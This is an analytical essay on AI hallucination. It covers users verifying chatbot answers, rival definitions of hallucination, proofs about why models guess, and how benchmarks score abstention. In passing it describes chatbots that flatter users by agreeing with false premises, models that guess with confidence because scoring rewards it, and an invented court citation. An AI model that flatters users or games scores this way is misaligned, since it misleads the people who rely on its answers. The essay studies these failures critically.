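For Reynolds, a user is part of the arrangement as long as her check can still change what happens to the output. We can extend this view by treating outputs as unfinished claims, which become full claims only when somebody verifies them and takes responsibility for them. We then don't need to decide whether chatbots assert anything, because the finished claim has a human author. Readers can question that author, which answers part of TsviBT's complaint about text with no thinker behind it. Reynolds makes a compatible point about the theory that chatbots produce make-believe. A sentence can be appropriate within the make-believe and false about the world, and once a person or institution puts it in a report, people can apply the usual checks for reports to it.

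Verification and responsibility can come apart. The lawyer who signed the filing in *Mata* took responsibility for the citations, but nobody had verified them.

Glyph, in *What Would A Serious AI Product Look Like?*, suggests an interface that fits this view: a worksheet with the model's output in one column and a checkbox beside every claim in the other. Glyph argues that skipping the checks is unsafe, but very easy and saves time. Current products carry a warning in small grey text, which Glyph reads as an attempt to push responsibility onto the user. People could tick the boxes without looking, but the lawyer who signed the filing would at least have seen from an empty box beside *Varghese* that nobody had looked the case up.

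Chatbots word their outputs as finished answers. "Does indeed exist", for example, sounds like a conclusion. Judging the whole exchange is sound advice for users, but a company can't fairly use it to excuse errors in replies that its product presents as answers.

### Users who stop, act or steer

Judging exchanges makes little difference to people who never ask a second question, because their exchange is a single question and answer. Communications of the ACM's *In Search of Better Search* notes that users often don't verify answers, and Caulfield sees students treat the first reply as the answer. A test that credits a chatbot with what it would have produced after a skilful follow-up overstates how well it serves these users. Caulfield wants platforms to nudge users to investigate further, but until they do, evaluators also need to score first answers.

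A false first answer can also do harm before anyone questions it. Caulfield recalls that early chatbots, which had no search, guessed where people should vote. Sometimes they gave the polling place from four years earlier, or another state's ID rules. A voter who reaches the wrong building just before the polls close can't be helped by a better second answer. The Blu-ray error was harmless because Caulfield had the current advertisement in front of him and hadn't bought anything yet. Judging the whole exchange is reasonable when the user has time to continue and can undo a mistake.

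Some users will steer. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Ben Stolovitz complains that ChatGPT "readily agrees with any premise you hand it — and brings citations". Caulfield's neutral wording removes the premise, but the user still decides when to stop. Suppose a chatbot gives a particular wrong answer to a neutral question 30% of the time. Someone who wants that answer could start up to four new conversations and stop as soon as she gets it. Her chance of success is

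$$1 - 0.7^4 \approx 76\%$$

Every question she asked was neutral, and the conversation she shows others will look like a fair inquiry. Caulfield's rule is to stop when no new explanations appear and the evidence increasingly favours one of them. An honest user can follow this rule, but a reader who sees only the last conversation can't tell whether she did.

### Whether the user has to know the answer already

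A sceptic could say that Caulfield's method works because he knows when the chatbot is wrong. For example, he knew the advertisement was current. A user who doesn't suspect an error has less reason to continue the exchange, and if the answer changes, she may not be able to tell which version is right.

Caulfield himself asked in September 2025 whether successful iteration requires already knowing the right answer, and he answered "No." In the interview he says that students should guide the chatbot towards the kinds of sources that suit the question, such as academic papers for one question or repair guides for a broken sink, and not towards an answer they want. A request for the evidence on both sides contains no hint of the right answer, and users can make it routinely, whether or not they suspect a mistake.

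Another of his examples supports this reply. A user tells the chatbot about a person who supposedly voted for George Washington. The chatbot first accepts the story and says the person is well known for a connection to both Washington and Lincoln. After the neutral follow-up, it calls the story impossible because the person lived in Connecticut, which held no popular vote in 1789. The reversal alone wouldn't show which answer was right, but a student who had never heard of this person could check the reason given in the second answer by looking up how Connecticut chose its electors.

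So the user needs to be able to recognise a suitable source and reach it, but she doesn't need to know the answer already. If Schwartz had asked ChatGPT for the evidence for and against *Varghese* being real, he might have received two fluent but unsupported lists. Without knowing anything about the case, he could have looked up the page ChatGPT cited and found a different decision there.

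## What counts as a hallucination

Researchers use the word "hallucination" for several different faults, so an output that counts as a hallucination in one study can count as a good answer in another. Someone who looks up *Varghese* in the law reports and finds a different case will probably say that ChatGPT hallucinated it, and most researchers would agree.

### From sharper pictures to chatbots

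In computing, "hallucination" first described something desirable. *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) traces the term to computer-vision research in 2000, in which programs "hallucinated" extra pixels to sharpen a blurry picture. Later researchers used the word for errors, such as when a captioning program mentioned objects that weren't in the photograph.

By 2017 researchers had noticed that translation systems sometimes produced a fluent sentence unrelated to the original. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) distinguishes failures that appear only after someone changes the input slightly, such as by misspelling a word, from those that occur on ordinary text. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2021), Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt studied "detached" translations, which are unrelated to the source,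 and "oscillatory" ones, which wrongly repeat words or phrases.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, writers in medicine, law and other fields began using the word "hallucination". Maleki and colleagues searched 14 databases and collected 333 definitions from papers published by October 2023. They found no agreement, even within a single field. One paper on translation described hallucinations as "fluent but irrelevant" and another as "fluent but inadequate". The second description could also cover a translation that only leaves something out.

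### The source, the world and the training data

Most later definitions build on the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations, which comes from research on summaries. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked trained annotators to compare one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles with the articles themselves. They counted any part of a summary that the article didn't support as a hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the article. For example, one system summarised an article about the London mayoral race and described Sadiq Khan, then a candidate, as a former mayor. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that isn't in the article, as when another system gave the candidate Zac Goldsmith the first name Nigel.

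*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines the two types slightly differently. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one makes a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts. If an article says that US regulators approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019, a summary that gives the year as 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine contains an extrinsic one, even if that is true.

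An extrinsic hallucination can be true. One system's summary dated the London election to 2016, which is correct but wasn't in the article. The BBC's own summary sentence, written by a journalist, also included 2016, so it too counts as a hallucination by this test. Maynez and colleagues accept such additions if they are correct and improve the summary. Ji and colleagues note that most researchers are warier, because nobody can check the addition against the source.

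This test needs a source, and a user who simply asks a chatbot a question hasn't supplied one. Many researchers therefore began to compare answers with the facts, which makes hallucination a failure of factuality. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, object to this and compare an output with the model's input and training data instead. Suppose a model's training data end in September 2023, and after the 2024 Games in Paris someone asks it which city hosted the latest Summer Olympics. It answers Tokyo. The answer matches the training data, so they call it a factual error but not a hallucination. If the model describes a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse, which doesn't exist, it does hallucinate, because nothing in its training data supports the description.

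This definition separates two faults that need different remedies. A search tool can fix an outdated answer, whereas a model that invents bookshops needs to learn to abstain. But under this definition, a model that repeats a myth from a web page it trained on isn't hallucinating, and outsiders often can't check for such cases because they can't see most training data. Bang and colleagues therefore ask models about Wikipedia articles, which they assume most leading models have trained on, and about things that don't exist. They also use "intrinsic" for any output that the input doesn't support, so the year 2016 in the election summary is an intrinsic hallucination under their labels but an extrinsic one under the older labels of Maynez and colleagues.

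Rathkopf (2025), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, a paper on AI in science, argues that training data are the wrong standard for identifying hallucinations. Scientists want a model that goes beyond its data, and if every departure from the data counted as a hallucination, some discoveries would too. He defines a hallucination as an output that non-strategically misrepresents its subject, where the error comes from the model's own generation and not from its training data or input.

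On this definition, whether an error counts as a hallucination depends on its origin. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview presented an April Fools' story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, calls this a hallucination. Rathkopf's definition would probably exclude it, because the falsehood was already in the page the system cited. One could reply that the page was a joke, which the system turned into a factual claim.

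### Errors that change and errors that stay

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use "confabulation" for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when they asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D, despite identical instructions. They distinguish confabulations from misconceptions that a model learned from its training data and repeats consistently, from systematic failures of reasoning, and from false answers that a model gives in pursuit of a reward.

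Repeating a question can expose a confabulation, because the answers differ, but a model that has learned a misconception will give the same wrong answer each time. Each repetition needs a new conversation, so that the model's input doesn't include its earlier answers.

Others use "confabulation" more broadly. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, apply it to models' false details in general. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, a philosophical paper on human memory, argues that a confabulation need not be false, because the same faulty process can produce a true memory or a false one. On that view, a model that picks a date at random and happens to be right has still confabulated, though not by Farquhar and colleagues' definition.

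### A definition with a reference world

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) argues that all these definitions share a structure and differ in what they treat as true. Its proposal, first made in December 2025, defines hallucination as inaccurate world modelling that a user can observe in the output. Before calling anything a hallucination, an evaluator must specify three things: a reference world (W), such as a source document, a database or a chess position; the view of that world given to the model, such as a few retrieved pages; and a conflict policy (P), which determines which source takes precedence when two disagree.

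The evaluator then splits the output y into separate claims, C(y), and labels each claim c as true, false or unknown. If x is the input and T is the labelling rule, the output hallucinates when at least one claim is false:

$$\exists\, c \in C(y):\ T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}$$

Suppose a user gives a model the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes "is a fictional character and has no real address". If the passage is the reference world, the reply is a hallucination because the claim about the address contradicts the passage. The claim that Holmes is fictional is unknown, because the passage doesn't mention it. If the reference world is the real world, both claims are true and the reply is not a hallucination. An evaluator who accepts both the passage and general knowledge needs a conflict policy to decide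 which takes priority. The verdict depends on that choice, even though the model can see the passage in every case.

Knowing what information a model had helps more to explain an error than to identify one. For example, a model with no documents says that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. The answer is a hallucination even though the model couldn't see the Nobel records. A search tool would give it access to more information and might prevent the error.

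The definition also covers agents, which are models that operate software. An agent hallucinates about a payment page if it says it is clicking "Submit" when the only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". If the agent saw both buttons correctly and pressed the wrong one, it would have made a planning mistake.

Liu and colleagues want "hallucination" to cover only wrong beliefs about the world, not cases in which a model is uncertain but answers confidently because its training rewarded confidence. But their formula can't exclude those cases, because it depends on whether a claim is false and not on why the model produced it. The formula also misses some invented claims. In one of their examples, a model replies that the fictional country of Freedonia has two million inhabitants. They label this claim "unknown", so it wouldn't by itself make the reply a hallucination, although Ji and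 colleagues would call it an extrinsic hallucination. An evaluator can make such claims count by ruling that the source is complete and that anything missing from it is false. The definition is most useful as a checklist of such choices.

### Five outputs compared

In the table, "yes" means that the output is a hallucination by that standard, and "no source" means that the standard doesn't apply.

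| Output | Goes beyond a supplied source | Lacks support in input or training data | False about the world | Wrong and arbitrary | World-model definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A summary adds a correct year that isn't in the article | Yes | Yes | No | No | Only if the article is the reference world |
| A true statement about boiling water cites a journal article that doesn't exist | No source | Yes | Yes, if the test checks citations | Yes, if the citation changes between samples | Yes, if the citation counts as a claim |
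| A model with old training data names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics | No source | No | Yes | No | Yes by today's facts, no by those of 2023 |
| A model guesses an obscure person's birthday correctly | No source | Yes | No | No | No |
| A story that the user requested describes a hotel on Mars | No source | Only if read as fact | Only if read as fact | Only if read as fact | Not if the story is the reference world |

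A test that scores only the statement about boiling water would pass the output with the invented citation, but the citation is what matters to a student who wants to check the statement.

The correctly guessed birthday is not a hallucination under any definition that requires an error. It is still a poor answer to rely on, because a model that picks birthdays at random is right about once in 365 attempts. Only the training-data definition counts it as a hallucination, because that definition depends on what information the model had.

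Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, exclude requested fiction because it is deliberate, whereas neither the designer nor the user intends a hallucination. Rathkopf reaches a similar conclusion by considering how people interpret an output. He describes a website that generates realistic pictures of nonexistent cats. The pictures misrepresent the world if a viewer takes them for photographs of particular cats, but anyone who knows which pictures the model made can avoid false conclusions. Likewise, the sentence about the Mars hotel would be a hallucination in a travel guide. A model can also make mistakes within a story, for example by giving the hotel ten rooms in one chapter and twelve in the next.

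### A misleading word

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external cause. Smith and colleagues object that language models have no sensory experiences and so can't mistake them for reality. Østergaard and others, cited by Maleki and colleagues, complain that the metaphor stigmatises people with schizophrenia by linking a symptom of their illness to machine errors. The United Nations University argues that the word makes errors sound like glitches in an emerging consciousness, which draws attention away from causes such as incomplete training data.

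The alternatives also have problems. "Confabulation" is also a medical term, and according to *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, people who confabulate typically believe their false memories. It is hard to establish that a model believes its false statements. "Bullshit" describes an attitude to truth and would apply to a model's correct answers as well. "Fabrication" suits an invented court decision but not a misread document. LIMSWiki's *Hallucination (artificial intelligence)* reports that Emily Bender and Nanna Inie have proposed "undesirable output", but that term would also cover a rude reply. Rathkopf suspects it is too late to replace "hallucination". The critics are right that the word needs explaining to the public, but a new name wouldn't settle whether an outdated answer counts as a hallucination.

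### Fabrication as the normal mode

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* that hallucination is not a malfunction, because the same procedure produces both true and false sentences. One of their prompts states that Aristotle learned important lessons from Galileo and asks how this influenced his philosophy. Aristotle died nearly 1,900 years before Galileo was born, but a model may accept the premise because both names are common in writing about astronomy. The same model often gives both men's dates correctly when asked.

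They concede that newer models are less likely to make this mistake, but they regard the improvement as a filter on an unchanged design. They also claim that a model has no way to decline to answer. A model must produce tokens, but these can spell out "I don't know" or a correction that Aristotle came first, and training can make such replies more likely. Using the same procedure for true and false outputs also doesn't make them equally good. People count a weather forecaster's wrong forecasts as errors even though she uses the same method every day.

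*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) separates false memorisation, in which an answer conflicts with facts in the training data, from false generalisation, in which an answer is wrong about a case the data didn't include. It argues that false generalisation is inescapable because no finite set of examples can guarantee correct answers about new cases. The same limit applies to people, and it doesn't determine how often a particular model will be wrong.

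### True claims that mislead

Other critics think the usual definitions are too narrow. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, argue that regulators and companies treat accuracy as the solution to hallucination and so overlook replies that are "not inaccurate" but mislead through selective emphasis, tone or the order of the points. Their taxonomy includes sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and "consensus illusion" (presenting one view of a disputed question as if everyone shared it).

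Suppose a patient who wants to take a drug asks a chatbot about it. The reply lists five real benefits but leaves out a serious side effect, and the patient could make a bad decision as a result. Neither a fact-checker nor Liu and colleagues' formula would find a false claim, because both cover only what the output contains.

Li and colleagues also describe an "accuracy paradox" in which users check a model's answers less as it becomes more accurate, so the remaining errors do more damage. Total harm rises only if the drop in checking outweighs the drop in errors. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong and users catch half of the errors, so 5% of answers mislead them. If users then stop checking altogether, they will be misled less often if the error rate has fallen to 1%, but more often if it has fallen only to 6%.

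Li and colleagues are right that a low hallucination rate doesn't mean a reply can be relied on. But calling one-sided or flattering replies hallucinations is less helpful, because anyone who wants to reduce invented citations then has to separate the two problems again. It would be better to test for misleading emphasis directly, for example by listing the facts a good answer should mention and checking which are missing. Users may not use the term the way researchers do, though. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites an audit of 103 research papers and a survey of 171 practitioners that found a gap between researchers' definitions and users' experience.

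### What a reported rate counts

If a test consisted of the first four outputs in the table, checked citations, and the invented citation changed between samples, the same model would have a hallucination rate of 75%, 50% or 25%, depending on the definition. Three of the four outputs are hallucinations by the training-data definition, two are false about the world, and one is a confabulation. The definitions can't simply be ranked from strict to lenient, because the training-data definition gives the highest rate here but doesn't count the outdated answer as a hallucination.

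Whether true additions count as hallucinations sometimes makes little difference. Maynez and colleagues found hallucinations in more than 70% of the summaries they examined, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones, which add information not in the source, were false. But the systems pretrained on other text had the largest share of true additions, so the choice may matter more for current models, which have trained on far more text.

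Liu and colleagues ask what it means to say a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%". Training a model to abstain could produce that result without teaching it anything new. A search tool could produce it for factual questions but do little for an agent that misreads a web page. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) accordingly combines a benchmark of answers based on supplied documents with three tasks from *HalluLens* that supply none.

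A rate also depends on whether the evaluator counts claims or whole outputs. For Liu and colleagues, one false claim is enough to make an output a hallucination. Suppose a model writes a report with 50 independent claims, each of which has a 99% chance of being true. The chance that at least one is false is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39.5\%$$

The relevant error rate is 1% for a user who needs a single fact from the report, but nearly 40% for a lawyer who has to sign the whole report.

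## Why models guess and what benchmarks measure

A model that lacks a fact can either guess or answer "I don't know." In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the authors, and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Models guess partly because of how they learn and partly because of how people score them.

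### Facts that appear once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) considers base models, which have only been trained to predict text. It covers only arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday. It excludes arithmetic because a model can learn its rules.

In their simplified world, each training document states at most one arbitrary fact, and everything in the training data is true. False statements of the same kind vastly outnumber true ones, and the training data contain no hint about which unseen statements are true.

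The argument starts with an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of the next batch of data that will be new is about equal to the share of the data so far made up of items that appeared exactly once. If 1,000 training documents each describe a lunch, and 200 of those lunches appear only once, then about 20% of further documents will describe lunches that the model has never seen.

A calibrated model, as Kalai and Vempala use the term, generates statements about as often as they occur in real text. It must therefore reserve about 20% of its probability for unseen lunches. It can't tell which of these took place, and nearly all the possible ones didn't, so about 20% of its statements will be false. With n training documents, the full result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

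$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{share seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300 \times \text{facts}}{\text{possible falsehoods}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With a million documents, the last term is only 0.7 percentage points. The third term is tiny for lunches, but for birthdays it is 300/364, or 82%, because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. This version is therefore uninformative about birthdays unless more than four-fifths of them appear only once.

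The bound also depends on what is assumed about unseen statements. If people eat the same lunch every day, for example, a model can learn their habits and will hallucinate less. *Innovation* (2026) explains that assuming only that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true makes the bound empty when there is enough training text. Kalai and Vempala avoid this by also assuming that all unseen statements have the same expected frequency. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in experiments, but its strength varied so much between models and datasets that they drew only qualitative conclusions.

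The result doesn't explain every invented fact. Kalai and Vempala point out that books and articles rarely appear only once, because authors, universities and indexes all list them. The statistics therefore don't force a model to invent references, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as another cause. Later decisions and databases also repeat the names of court decisions, so the result is a poor explanation of *Varghese*. It also doesn't explain false summaries of a supplied document, because a model could in principle check those against the document.

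### Telling valid statements from invalid ones

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues generalise the argument by comparing writing with a yes-or-no test. Half of the test items are valid statements from the kind of text the model trained on, and half are errors drawn at random. Any model can take this test. If E is the set of possible errors, a statement counts as "valid" for the model when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The main result is

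$$\text{err} \ge 2 \times \text{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's own statements that are errors, err_test is the share of test items it gets wrong, and V is the set of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often real text contains them.

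The factor of 2 comes from the two ways a model can fail the test. If the model accepts an error, it generates that error with a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|, which is more than twice the error's 1/(2|E|) share of the test. If the model rejects valid statements, it generates them less often than they appear in real text. But a model with a small δ still places about as much probability below the threshold as real text does. The valid statements there are too few to account for all of that probability, so the rest goes to errors. If the other two terms are small, a model that gets 10% of the test wrong will therefore make errors in about 20% of its statements or more.

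δ is likely to be small in a base model. If it were large, scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down would improve the model's predictions, and training tends to make such easy improvements. This argument doesn't depend on the model generating one word at a time, and it holds even if the training text has no errors and contains many examples of "I don't know".

The new result, applied to arbitrary facts, closes the gap for birthdays. If a model trains on a billion question-and-answer examples, and 20% of them concern birthdays that appear only once, the corrections now total about one percentage point. A calibrated base model must therefore err at least 19% of the time.

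Other errors occur because a model is too weak for the task. An old-fashioned model that predicts each word from only the previous two can't distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of". If it has to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", it errs at least half the time. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which it receives as tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word and found one. A better model can avoid errors of this kind, but reasoning can't recover a birthday that was never in the training data. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, makes the same distinction between one-off details and recurring regularities such as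 grammar.

### Every model is wrong somewhere

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses a different argument to reach a broader conclusion, that hallucination in language models cannot be eliminated. It assumes a world where every question has exactly one correct answer, which some computer program could work out. A model hallucinates if it answers at least one question incorrectly.

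Their proof adapts the diagonal argument that Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They number all the models, including every stage of each model's training, and all possible questions. Then they define the correct answers so that every model is wrong at least once. The correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. To make every model wrong infinitely often, they choose a correct answer to each question that differs from the answers of all models up to that number. The correct answer to question 50, for example, differs from the answers of the first 50 models.

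Xu and colleagues conclude that models will inevitably hallucinate if people use them as general problem solvers. Their proof shows that there is some possible set of correct answers for which the models will get some wrong, but it doesn't show that the real facts about birthdays or court decisions form such a set.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument and calls hallucination "pervasive rather than exceptional". That doesn't follow, because a model can be wrong on infinitely many inputs and still be wrong very rarely. There are infinitely many powers of ten, but only seven among the whole numbers up to a million. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version of the theorem, in which every model hallucinates when judged against the same set of acceptable answers, and still argues that developers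 can make the errors negligible.

### Models that say "I don't know"

None of these results rules out a model that abstains. Xu and colleagues allow only one correct output per question, so "I don't know" usually counts as a hallucination in their formal setup. Their theorem therefore limits how many questions a model can answer correctly. It doesn't determine whether the model answers the rest falsely or declines to answer them.

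The other two results concern calibrated models, and a model doesn't have to be calibrated. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". It never hallucinates. It says "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in real text, which makes its δ large enough to escape the bound. Kalai and Vempala likewise write that their result should not "be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable".

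"Calibration" can refer to how well a model predicts text or to how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy. A model that says "I don't know" to every obscure question is badly calibrated in the first sense but can still be well calibrated in the second. OpenAI found that GPT-4's base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but became less so after reinforcement learning, which trains the model further by rewarding preferred replies. Kalai and Vempala see this as a sign that later training trades calibration for fewer hallucinations, although they note that the test didn't measure calibration in their sense.

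A model that always abstains is useless. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* states that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer. How often a model should abstain depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

### Why a guess pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, are why models still guess after further training. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its grading scale may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

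Under right-or-wrong marking, a random guess at a birthday is worth 1/365 of a point on average and a blank is worth nothing, so a guess always pays. The remedy is an old one from school examinations. The examiner picks a confidence threshold t, awards 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p can then expect

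$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points for answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version.) Answering at 60% confidence is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain. Answering at 90% is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points.

The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the remaining 30, while the second guesses and gets 3 of them right. The second model ranks higher on accuracy, with 73 correct answers to 70. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, its 27 errors lower its score to −8, and the first model ranks higher with 70.

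According to Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. But o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

The *Nature* version proposes an "open rubric", which tells the model the scoring rule along with the question. The paper tests this on SimpleQA with four leading models of late 2025, using a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Without a stated rule, the safeguard reduced every model's errors but also its accuracy, which fell from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. With a stated penalty of 1 point, it raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.55 for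 Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5.

The experiment also measured how well the models judge when to abstain. Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if it answers exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold. A tester can check this by changing the penalty, without asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage. All four models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. Without the safeguard, they scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering.

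This is good evidence that accuracy scores discourage a useful safeguard. It is weaker evidence that benchmarks are the main reason models still guess, because the experiment did not compare models trained under different scoring rules. Kalai and colleagues also admit that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that behaves well under an open rubric may still guess in ordinary use.

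### From SimpleQA to AA-Omniscience

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a benchmark that tests whether models "know what they know". Its questions were hard for GPT-4 and had a single indisputable answer. One question asks for the years when the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. A grader marks each reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. Bang and colleagues report that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered less than 40% of the questions correctly. A year later Gemini 3 Pro reached 71%. Companies often quoted accuracy alone, although Wei, Nguyen and colleagues had wanted to credit models for declining to answer.

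*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, the humanities and social sciences, health, law, software, and science. An AI agent drafted them from authoritative sources and revised or discarded the ambiguous ones. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for the Privy Council case decided in 2020. To make sure the questions were hard enough, the team also tried them on models from many companies.

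Models answer from memory, without search or documents. The instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If a model must give the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If it replies that it isn't certain, the reply counts as not attempted.

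If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, the benchmark reports three figures:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}$$

$$\text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The net score is the penalty rule with t = 0.5, since it deducts 1 point for each wrong answer. At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. A program that abstained on every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth. Despite the instructions, the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%. GPT-5, on its high reasoning setting, answered 39% of the questions correctly and about 49% incorrectly, a hallucination rate of 81%.

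Scores have risen quickly since then. An earlier version of the leaderboard, from about April 2026, listed a best accuracy of 57% and a lowest hallucination rate of 17%. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, leaving 3,000, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. On this harder set, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

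### What 4.2% is a percentage of

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the model hallucinated at 4.2% "on factual questions". Artificial Analysis calculates the rate by dividing the wrong answers by the questions that the model didn't answer correctly, rather than by all the questions, so 4.2% doesn't mean about four wrong answers in every 100 questions.

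Voss says that Gemini 4 Carbon answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. Suppose it got 50 out of 100 right. The 4.2% rate applies only to the other 50, so the model gave about 2 wrong answers, half as many as the headline suggests. It abstained or gave a partial answer on the remaining 48. If it got only 45 right, it would have given about 2.3 wrong answers.

For other models the misreading makes a much bigger difference. Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy and net score imply about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. It failed to answer 21 of the 100 correctly, so its hallucination rate is about 12/21, or 57%. Someone who read 57% as a share of all questions would think the model was wrong almost five times as often as it was. The last two rows of the table describe imaginary models.

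| Model, per 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of correct and wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, if it gets 50 right | 50 | 2 | 48 | 4% | 4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 13% |
| A weak model that rarely answers | 5 | 1 | 94 | 1% | 17% |
| A strong model that always answers | 99 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 1% |

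The hallucination rate measures what a model does when it lacks the right answer, but gives little indication of how often it lacks one. A very small model can therefore have the lowest rate. In an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, with about a billion parameters, far fewer than leading models usually have.

The hallucination rate can also penalise a correct answer. Artificial Analysis's overall index of model ability gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Claude Fable 5.2's figures contribute about 7.9 + 2.14 = 10.04 points. If it answered one more question in 100 correctly instead of abstaining, its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%, but its hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 to 12/20, and the total would fall to 10.0. By contrast, an extra correct answer always raises the net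 score.

### What a score says about one answer

To judge how likely an answer is to be right, a user can start by calculating the model's accuracy on the benchmark from the three published figures. Claude Fable 5.2 gave about 79 correct answers for every 12 wrong ones, so about 87% of its definite answers were right. That would be a reasonable starting point for the user's own question if it resembled those in the benchmark and she used the same model, settings and instructions.

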